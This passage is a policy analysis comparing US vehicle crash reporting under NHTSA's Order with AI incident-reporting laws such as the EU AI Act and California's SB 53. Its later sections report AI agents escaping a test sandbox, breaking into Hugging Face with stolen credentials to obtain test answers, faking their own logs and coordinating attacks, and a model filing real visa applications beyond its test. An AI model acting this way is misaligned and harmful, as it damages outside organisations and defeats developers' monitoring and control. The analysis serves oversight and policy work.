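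Police reports don't fill this gap. Texas's crash form has a field for automation, but *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024) found that officers recorded automation in only 4,645 vehicles, or 0.23 percent of those in crashes between March 2023 and July 2024. The level of automation was unknown for nearly half of the 4,645. The form records whether a car had automation, which is easier to establish than whether the driver was using it.

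### What Tesla's telemetry misses

Tesla's telemetry system is the closest thing in everyday use to the proposed mandate, but it misses many crashes. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives crash data when the car fires a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a hood lifter that protects pedestrians. Airbags deployed in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police reported in 2021. The car also needs cellular coverage and an antenna that survives the impact to send data. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's telematics had missed, and it noted that Tesla is unaware of some severe crashes.

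Missing minor crashes matters less for compliance, since the Order excludes most minor Level 2 crashes. But a driver can go to the hospital after a crash in which no airbag or other safety device deploys, and a cyclist can be badly hurt by a car whose sensors barely register the contact. Telemetry detects only crashes that meet its trigger, so a manufacturer that relied on it alone would miss these crashes.

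A transmitted record doesn't always show what happened. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, drawing on video, vehicle logs and Tesla's accounts where it had them. It couldn't determine the cause of 131 and set aside another 81 because they were unrelated or because Autopilot wasn't fully engaged.

### A cleaner comparison from hospitals

All the evidence from cars is limited because the companies with good telemetry and those without it sell different cars to different drivers. Medical researchers have run a better kind of test, which applies two ways of finding incidents to the same set of events.

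*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen et al., 2011) examined 795 patient records from three US hospitals. Reviewers searched each record for triggers, which are signs that something may have gone wrong, such as an order for a drug that reverses an overdose. When they found one, they read further to decide whether the patient had been harmed. This method found 354 adverse events, whereas the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four.

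The researchers also tried a more automated method, which scans the codes hospitals assign at discharge. It found 35, far more than four but a tenth of what trained people found when they used a trigger to decide where to look. The hospitals needed no new sensors, because the evidence was already in the charts.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a US federal study, reached a similar result with a different sample. The health department's inspector general estimated that these systems captured 14 percent of the harm to hospitalized Medicare patients. Hospitals said that staff hadn't seen most of the missing events as something to report. That supports the idea that a lot of underreporting happens because people don't recognize incidents, which triggers can help with, and not only because they decide to hide them.

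These figures don't transfer directly to cars or AI agents. An adverse event in a hospital can be mild and ambiguous, whereas an airbag deployment is neither, so the gap for serious car crashes should be smaller. An agent's trace is more like a patient's chart than an airbag signal, because it is long and mostly routine, and someone has to interpret it. The hospital studies suggest that triggers would find many more incidents in such traces if someone reviews what they flag.

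### What the NTSB asked for, and what NHTSA has done

In its letters of April 14, NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to have better monitoring of the driver's attention and telematics that notify the maker of reportable crashes. It also asked that the cars be required to record whether the automation was available and engaged, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults.

No car can do exactly what the telematics recommendation asks, because airbag deployment is the only one of the Order's four Level 2 criteria that a car can reliably detect. The NTSB envisions a simpler signal that reports when the airbags or seat-belt tensioners have fired, along with the current or recent status of the Level 2 system. This would have detected both BlueCruise crashes. It shouldn't require much new hardware, as 16 makers already offer automatic crash notification free on at least some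 2024 models, and the EU has required a version of it since 2018. But it would apply only to new cars, leaving out the millions of Level 2 cars already on the road.

The recording request dates from 2017. After a fatal Level 2 crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB recommended that the Department of Transportation define the data investigators need and that NHTSA require new cars to record it. It also asked NHTSA to require companies to report crashes and the miles driven with automation on. In 2020 the board rated the lack of progress unacceptable. In March 2026 it closed all three recommendations, again rating progress unacceptable, and replaced them with new ones that don't cover mileage, although mileage would help more than any other figure to show whether Tesla's drivers crash more or Tesla just learns of more of their crashes.

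In December 2024, NHTSA extended the recording time required of event data recorders from five seconds to 20 and raised the rate from two samples a second to ten, without adding any requirements about automation. Its agenda that fall also included a first step toward a rule on recording partial automation, but NHTSA terminated that project in 2025. Since 2022, the EU has required new models to record the state of their safety systems around a crash, and the NTSB judges that this effectively captures Level 2 use as well.

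The NTSB asked for a response within 90 days, by mid-July. Six weeks after the letters, NHTSA published *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its notice on renewing approval for the Order. The notice addressed a related proposal from Consumer Reports but wasn't a reply to the NTSB. *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* had cited the BlueCruise crashes and argued that a maker technically able to receive data from its cars should have a duty to identify and report incidents.

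This is a lighter measure than a telemetry mandate because it would require companies to use what they have but not to install anything. It would have applied to Ford, which had the connection but not the crash signal. It could discourage a maker from building the connection, unless NHTSA required the connection too.

NHTSA kept its definition of notice and pointed out that the definition is "not limited to information received only from telematics". This doesn't answer the objection, which was about information that companies could collect but don't. The agency added that its planned rulemaking to make the Order permanent may give the public another chance to comment on the Order's scope.

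## What has the crash data been worth so far?

The Order's crash reports have helped NHTSA investigate several driving systems, and at least one of those investigations ended in a very large recall. The reports have also given researchers good evidence that Waymo's robotaxis crash less often than human drivers. The reports are much less useful for comparing companies, because the Order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and they can't reveal dangerous driving that hasn't yet caused a crash.

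The database is growing quickly. The office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat who wants NHTSA to collect more data, says it recorded over 3,000 crashes between 2021 and mid-2025, with 53 deaths and 303 injuries. By September 2026, Electrek had counted nearly 4,000 crashes from Tesla alone, still about 85 percent of all Level 2 reports, which implies a Level 2 total of around 4,600. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that July 2026 was Tesla's worst month so far, with 236 crashes, four of them fatal. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), a NHTSA analysis, counted 1,493 separate crashes involving ADS vehicles from July 2021 to June 2025.

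### Investigations and recalls

NHTSA says the Level 2 reports have informed investigations, but it didn't name those investigations in its May notice. How each one started matters, because a report that alerts NHTSA to a problem is worth more than one added to an investigation that is already open.

The Order didn't prompt the Autopilot investigation, the largest so far, but it gave NHTSA a much stronger case. NHTSA opened the investigation in August 2021 after Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes, in crashes going back to 2018. Reports filed under the Order then added hundreds more crashes, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen their checks on drivers' attention.

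The Order's role is clearer in an investigation of Full Self-Driving, the Tesla Level 2 system that also handles city streets. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024, citing four reports under the Order. In each, the car crashed after driving into sun glare, fog, dust or similar conditions, and one of the crashes killed a pedestrian. A local police department would have seen only one of these crashes and had no reason to connect it with the others.

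A year later, NHTSA opened another investigation of the same system, partly because cars had run red lights. It cited six crash reports filed under the Order, 18 complaints and a news story. Most cars that run a red light don't hit anything, so it makes sense that drivers' complaints outnumbered the crash reports.

The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes an investigation of the robotaxi company that began in May 2026 over 16 crashes, mostly in Dallas. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to slow for stopped ones, each time with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. In August the company recalled 223 vehicles to fix the software. One crash caused a minor injury that didn't require a hospital visit. Crashes this mild rarely make the news, so NHTSA probably found most of them through the Order.

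Reports probably add less when crashes are severe enough to become known anyway. NHTSA is investigating comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

Nobody has worked out how many of these defects NHTSA would have found without the Order. The low-visibility investigation is the best evidence that the Order helps NHTSA find some of them sooner, and the Avride investigation is probably the next best. In both, the crashes were too scattered or too minor for anyone else to see a pattern.

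### Dangerous driving without a crash

The Order does not require an operator to report that its robotaxi drove past a stopped school bus if the car hit nobody, even though this is dangerous. A defect of this kind affected Waymo's whole fleet and came to light because someone filmed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after news coverage of the incident, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct the behavior.

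In a similar case, NHTSA received a petition in September 2026 alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, with links to three videos as evidence. NHTSA opened a review on October 9 covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and its summary lists no crashes. The agency hasn't yet decided whether the allegation deserves a full investigation.

Speeding should be easy for the operator to detect. A robotaxi has to measure its own speed and location to drive, so the operator could compare its logs with school-zone limits and count the violations. The Order gives the operator no reason to do this and doesn't require it to report the result. Telemetry could help, but only if the law also covered events other than crashes.

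### Is Waymo safer than human drivers?

The most useful research from the Order's data concerns Waymo, which voluntarily publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human at the wheel. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two studies led by Kusano, a Waymo researcher. The first, from 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury than human benchmarks would predict, and 55 percent fewer crashes reported to police. The second, from 2025, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

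Waymo has an interest in these results, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. It compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas between 2021 and 2024, leaving out freeways, where Waymo didn't yet drive without a human.

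Most of the work was cleaning the data. The dataset started with 1,692 records from all companies with highly automated vehicles, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. About a quarter of those happened off public roads or under manual control, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Excluding these and two reports with inadequate narratives left 736.

The researchers then read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

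| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate divided by human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Known nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Rear-ended another vehicle | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Rear-ended by another vehicle | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
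| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

The overall result is strong, because even at the top of the interval, Waymo's crash rate is 60 percent below that of human drivers. We can learn almost nothing from the cyclist figure, since three crashes are consistent with anything from about a third of the human rate to almost four times it.

The injury figure somewhat overstates Waymo's safety because nearly half of the 64 cars had nobody inside to injure. For another seven crashes, it is unknown whether anyone was injured. If all seven had injured someone, Waymo's injury rate would be 0.42 per million miles, still about 72 percent below the human rate for known injuries.

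A bigger worry is that the researchers had to judge which crashes to count from narratives that were often vague. They counted every "maybe" against the automated vehicles, which should make the estimate cautious. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco.

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on the Order. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. Crash reports and claims agree, so Waymo's cars very likely crashed much less than human drivers in these cities. But the IIHS study covers only about a quarter of the 200 million driverless miles Waymo had driven by February 2026, and none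 on freeways.

### Why crash counts can't rank companies

Teoh and colleagues also found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, and 10 involving Zoox. They couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company because neither had published suitable mileage data.

Suppose two robotaxi fleets operate in the same city and report every crash. In one year, Fleet A has 60 crashes in 30 million miles and Fleet B has 20 in 4 million. Fleet B has five crashes per million miles and Fleet A has two, even though Fleet A looks three times as dangerous by crash count alone. If Fleet B had driven 20 million miles with the same 20 crashes, it would have had one crash per million miles, half of Fleet A's rate.

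Even total mileage may not be enough to compare the fleets' safety. Suppose both fleets have six crashes per million miles downtown and one per million in the suburbs. Fleet A does 20 percent of its driving downtown, and Fleet B does 80 percent. They would then have the figures above, 60 crashes over 30 million miles and 20 over 4 million, even though they drive equally well in each place.

IIHS (2026) has therefore asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and location. Waymo supports the institute's call for more robust reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), which is unsurprising because mileage data makes Waymo look good. Companies with worse figures have less reason to volunteer them, so voluntary disclosure is likely to make the industry look safer than it is.

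NHTSA has refused to add mileage reporting to the Order. It can demand the figures during an investigation, but the public can't. When NHTSA opened its investigation of Avride, the company said its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage. That may well be true, but nobody can check it from the Order's database.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* gets around the problem by comparing the mix of crashes instead of the rate. If single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human drivers' crashes, robotaxis may be especially good at avoiding them. This method works for every company that files reports. However, the share would also shrink if robotaxis had just as many single-vehicle crashes and far more of every other kind, so the method can't show whether a fleet is safe.

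### The Autonomous Vehicle Safety Data Act

Mullin's bill, the Autonomous Vehicle Safety Data Act, would address several of these gaps. It would write the Order's crash reporting into law and require companies to report the miles they drive on public roads, unplanned stoppages, and any effects on police, emergency responders or public transit. A robotaxi that stalls in front of a fire engine would then appear in federal data even if there was no collision.

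Brooks (2026), who directs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, supported the SELF DRIVE Act in testimony to a House subcommittee. He called the Order "a powerful tool in NHTSA's enforcement efforts" but warned that NHTSA changes it often and could revoke it at any time. A statute would be harder to undo. The bill would also collect mileage data, but only for ADS vehicles and only for a few years.

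Brooks describes Mullin's bill as covering Level 2 vehicles too. If its mileage rule applied to them, it would supply the figure missing from comparisons between Tesla and other makers. The rule might also indirectly require some telemetry. A robotaxi company knows how far its own fleet drives, but a carmaker can't know how far its customers drive with Level 2 engaged unless the cars record the distance and send it back. Neither mileage nor stoppage reports would show that a car had sped through a school zone.

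### Redacted narratives

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions its automation was designed for, and the narrative. Once a company properly files a request, NHTSA withholds the field at least until the agency's chief counsel rules on the request.

Tesla uses this by far the most. Electrek found that the company redacts the narrative in 99.9 percent of its Level 2 reports and the other two fields in virtually all of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost no narratives. It is hard to believe that practically every Tesla crash description contains a trade secret, though the company may have more technical detail to protect because its cars send back more data.

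Tesla has published at least one narrative for its robotaxis, from Dallas in September 2026, which The Machine Record reproduces in *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. The form's coded fields list a collision with an "other fixed object" and a minor injury. According to the narrative, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour near a work zone, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. From the coded fields alone, a researcher might have counted this as a robotaxi hitting a pole.

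NHTSA can still read the full report, so redaction mainly hurts outsiders. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. The software version is also hidden, so outsiders can't tell whether crashes became more common after an update or whether a fix worked.

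Electrek recovers some of this information by matching reports to news stories, using visible fields such as the city, vehicle and time. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported more matches from an ongoing investigation. The matching is slow, and it favors fatal crashes because newspapers cover them.

Robotaxi researchers face a milder version of the problem. Companies had redacted parts of nearly all the narratives that Teoh and colleagues read, and had blacked out a few entirely. IIHS wants NHTSA to ban the redaction of whole narratives, and it questions why companies hide road names that other federal crash databases include. Consumer Reports argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely count as confidential. NHTSA replies that federal law limits what it can release, but it has promised to keep reviewing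 the redactions.

### What the reports cost

NHTSA estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year on the Order, at a cost of about $2.4 million. The estimate was 31,319 hours under the previous version, and NHTSA attributes the drop to the looser rules of 2025 and companies' growing experience. It assumes that each report takes one hour of an engineer's time and 20 minutes from each of three other people, one of them a lawyer, for about $253 in labor. NHTSA's own staff spend another 6,582 hours a year screening the reports, at a cost of about $708,000, which brings the official total to about $3.1 million a year.

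Carmakers say this is far too low. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), points out that a company must review every crash it hears about to decide whether the Order covers it, while NHTSA counts only the reports companies file. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year under an older reporting program. The group expects the work to grow because roughly half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year offered a common form of Level 2 assistance.

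This objection is fair. If each of those 18,000 cases took an hour to check, at NHTSA's average labor cost of $126 an hour, screening would add roughly $2.3 million a year and bring the companies' total costs to about $5.4 million. The true figure could be higher, because the Order defines notice more broadly than the older program does. It could also be lower, because many of the cases don't involve Level 2 vehicles and companies already have to process them for the older program.

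The Alliance also complains, correctly, that nobody has tried to weigh this burden against the safety benefit. But the Department of Transportation values a prevented death at more than $13 million in its cost-benefit analyses, so at $5.4 million a year the Order would pay for itself by preventing one death every two years or so. That seems plausible for a program that contributed to a recall of two million cars, though nobody has shown how many lives the recall saved.

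The Alliance would rather drop Level 2 reporting and rely on consumer complaints and the older program. That would spare carmakers most of the screening, but without Level 2 reporting NHTSA would not have received the four reports behind the low-visibility investigation. Telemetry could reduce the screening work and keep the reports. The Alliance notes that an airbag deployment is the most common reason a crash becomes reportable under the current rules. With the airbag and Level 2 signal that the NTSB wants, a company would have the answers to the two main screening questions before anyone there reviewed the crash.

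## What must AI developers report today, and what slips through?

No law in force requires an AI agent to detect and report its own incidents. Existing laws require the developer to report, much as the Order requires carmakers to, but only once the developer knows about the incident. Their reporting thresholds are also far higher than the Order's. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, and California officials decided that the state's AI safety law didn't require a report.

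### The laws on the books

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days after awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest cases | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Probably little effect until the main high-risk rules apply |
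| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | The state | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | The state | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |

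Both EU duties use the same definition of a serious incident, which SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces. An incident or malfunction qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

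Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. As Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains, providers of these systems must notify national market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe products. According to the compliance guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a provider may file an incomplete report first and finish it later, as companies can under the Order. The European Commission gave August 2026 as the start date, but the EU has since postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. Article 73 probably has little practical effect until those requirements apply.

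Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the few companies with the most powerful general-purpose models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

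A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, fills in the details of Article 55. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses, whereas the code asks companies to consider them when they identify risks and reassess their safety frameworks. The code also lists ways to monitor a released model, such as watching public forums and software repositories for patterns of use. A company that follows the code should therefore be looking for problems, but it has to report only serious incidents.

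California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its 15-day limit for reporting incidents drops to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). Developers and the public can file reports through a web portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

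The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for large developers at $1 million per violation. A company can owe that much under the Order for filing one crash report 36 days late.

California's incident reports are confidential. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts them from public-records requests and requires the state to publish only an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reported. Outsiders can't tell what an absence of reports means, just as they can't with an empty month under the Order.

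The New York and Illinois laws will bring faster reports, but about the same few events. Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition the three states share.

### Logging without reporting

Article 12 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring built-in telemetry. Providers must build high-risk systems that can automatically record events over their lifetime. These logs are meant to help people spot risks and monitor how the system behaves. However, the logs stay with the provider or the company using the system. Article 12 doesn't require the system to decide whether an event was an incident or to send anything to anyone.

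A provider could therefore comply with both Article 12 and Article 73 and still miss an incident. Suppose an AI system that screens job applicants starts rejecting everyone over 50. The log records each rejection, but nobody reads the log, so the provider never becomes aware of the problem and the 15-day reporting period never starts. Ford similarly had records that nobody had matched after the Philadelphia crash.

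Article 12 also leaves out most AI agents, because it covers only high-risk systems. An agent that books flights or deletes test data doesn't count as high-risk just because it can do damage.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The company had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages.

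The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test and broke in to get them, partly with stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, largely by using its own AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system that had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its test until days after Hugging Face had stopped it, and it told the public on July 21.

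OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. It had also noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. The models with the fewest restrictions ran without guardrails that OpenAI's customers get by default. A telemetry mandate that covered only released products would have left the same gap.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an outside investigation in late August. It found that the agents had left messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. An incident report based on those logs would have been wrong in places, which is a good reason to keep logs where agents can't edit them.

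### Why California's law didn't apply

On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that three of them require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nothing of this sort happened at Hugging Face. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer, and it has three conditions:

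- The model must use deceptive techniques against the developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It must do so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".
- The incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The evidence on deception changed after Snow spoke. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to finish the task. About two weeks after the hearing, the METR investigation reported the faked logs, which look a lot like an attempt to defeat monitoring.

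KQED reads the evaluation clause as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading seems better, because the test was designed to elicit hacking on a set task in a controlled environment, and as far as they know OpenAI hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. If any evaluation were enough to exclude an incident, a developer would never have to report a model that deceived it during, say, an arithmetic test.

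The remaining condition is catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet. Nearly every improvement in a model's abilities increases the damage it could do, and a break-in with no injuries and limited losses is far less serious than 50 deaths. But hundreds of agents jointly attacking a company without instructions is arguably much better evidence of danger than a higher benchmark score. Reasonable officials could disagree about this, and under SB 53 the developer makes the first judgment.

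Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that SB 53 requires a developer to establish deception and increased risk before it owes a report, even though an investigation following a report would try to find out those very things. By contrast, the Order requires a company to report an alleged crash even if it doesn't believe the allegation. When SB 53 does apply, the developer has to report little more than a date and a short summary, which wouldn't have shown how strong the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to notice the attack, or whether similar things had happened before.

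SB 53 is largely meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a response to lawmakers' uncertainty about AI risks, meant to give them more information for future policy. The law therefore ought to have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which was probably the most informative AI incident of the year.

The public still learned a great deal, because OpenAI published its own account and let outside investigators in. But OpenAI set the terms, including an 18-day window and an agreement not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, and a less cooperative company could have offered nothing.

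State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. OpenAI now partly agrees. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants a tougher version of SB 53, which it had opposed.

### Why the EU got a report

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face hack, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, probably because the hack came closer to the EU's reporting threshold than to California's. Fischer and Presta note that nonbinding Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code of practice also makes reporting less risky, because its signatories recognize that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". A company that stays silent about an ambiguous case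 risks a fine, rather than the awkward questions that a report might bring.

Whether OpenAI had to report is less clear. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta point out that nobody died or was hurt, critical infrastructure kept running, and it is hard to identify a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Without the guidance, the hack arguably falls outside the definition.

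The AI Act may not apply to a model that escapes during testing, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act mainly regulates models that companies have put on the EU market, and at least one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. If an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, read a few files on a Belgian company's server and did nothing else, its developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover the model and that the incident wasn't serious. The voluntary scheme that Nvidia and others are drafting would cover this case, because it counts unauthorized access regardless of intent.

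OpenAI seems to have read the duty narrowly. Euractiv reported that the company filed nothing about two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German website as an improvised message board. In the other, outside security researchers found that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI said its agents had done harmless tasks and fetched public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest.

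Outsiders have to guess whether OpenAI filed a report on the German case, because accounts conflict. Hennis, citing remarks by a Commission spokesperson, wrote that it had. Euractiv, which covered the same remarks, reported that it hadn't, and is more likely to be right.

The Hugging Face report didn't satisfy the AI Office. In October it emerged that the office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had sent both companies formal information requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews story. The requests to Anthropic concern break-ins at three outside organizations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still listed the questioning as a current development in late November. The power to request more information is probably more useful than the initial report, since California's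 law left the state to rely on OpenAI's published account.

### Twenty visa applications

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

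Anthropic reported this incident to the government voluntarily; probably no AI law required it to. Three of SB 53's four incident categories don't apply because nobody was hurt. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer, but this model seems to have submitted the applications openly, with no sign that it was trying to deceive Anthropic. The EU's definition of a serious incident doesn't apply either, because 20 nearly blank applications don't seriously harm anyone's property or rights.

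It was still worth reporting because the model treated a broken test page as a reason to find the live one, and the same habit would be much more dangerous in a test involving payments or medical orders. A government that heard about the visa forms could ask other developers whether their models do the same. This is the usual argument for collecting near misses, and it is stronger for AI models than for most products because one model may be running in thousands of places at once.

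### Late detection and late disclosure

The same set of disclosures included a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October, so nearly all of the delay came before detection. If the tip had been a critical safety incident under SB 53, the company could have taken two months to notice it and still met the 15-day deadline.

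Companies have also delayed reporting incidents they already knew about. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

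Telemetry with a good trigger could have shortened the Philadelphia delay from months to minutes. It would not have helped in the Australian case, because OpenAI already had the facts. A short deadline with a named recipient would have helped there, without requiring new technology. The Hugging Face and RubyGems cases are less clear-cut. OpenAI had some warning signs before the Hugging Face incident and still disputes part of what happened at RubyGems, so better records would probably have helped in both.

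Somebody eventually found all of these incidents and made them public, so they cannot show how many others remain undiscovered.

### What Washington has asked for

No federal law requires AI developers to report dangerous behavior by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the general rules that sometimes apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. These rules cover harm to investors and to people whose data was exposed, so they don't require a company to report an agent's behavior unless it causes one of those harms. The duty to report can also fall on the victim. If the attack on Hugging Face had exposed customers' personal data, Hugging Face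 would have had to notify them, even though OpenAI's models carried out the attack.

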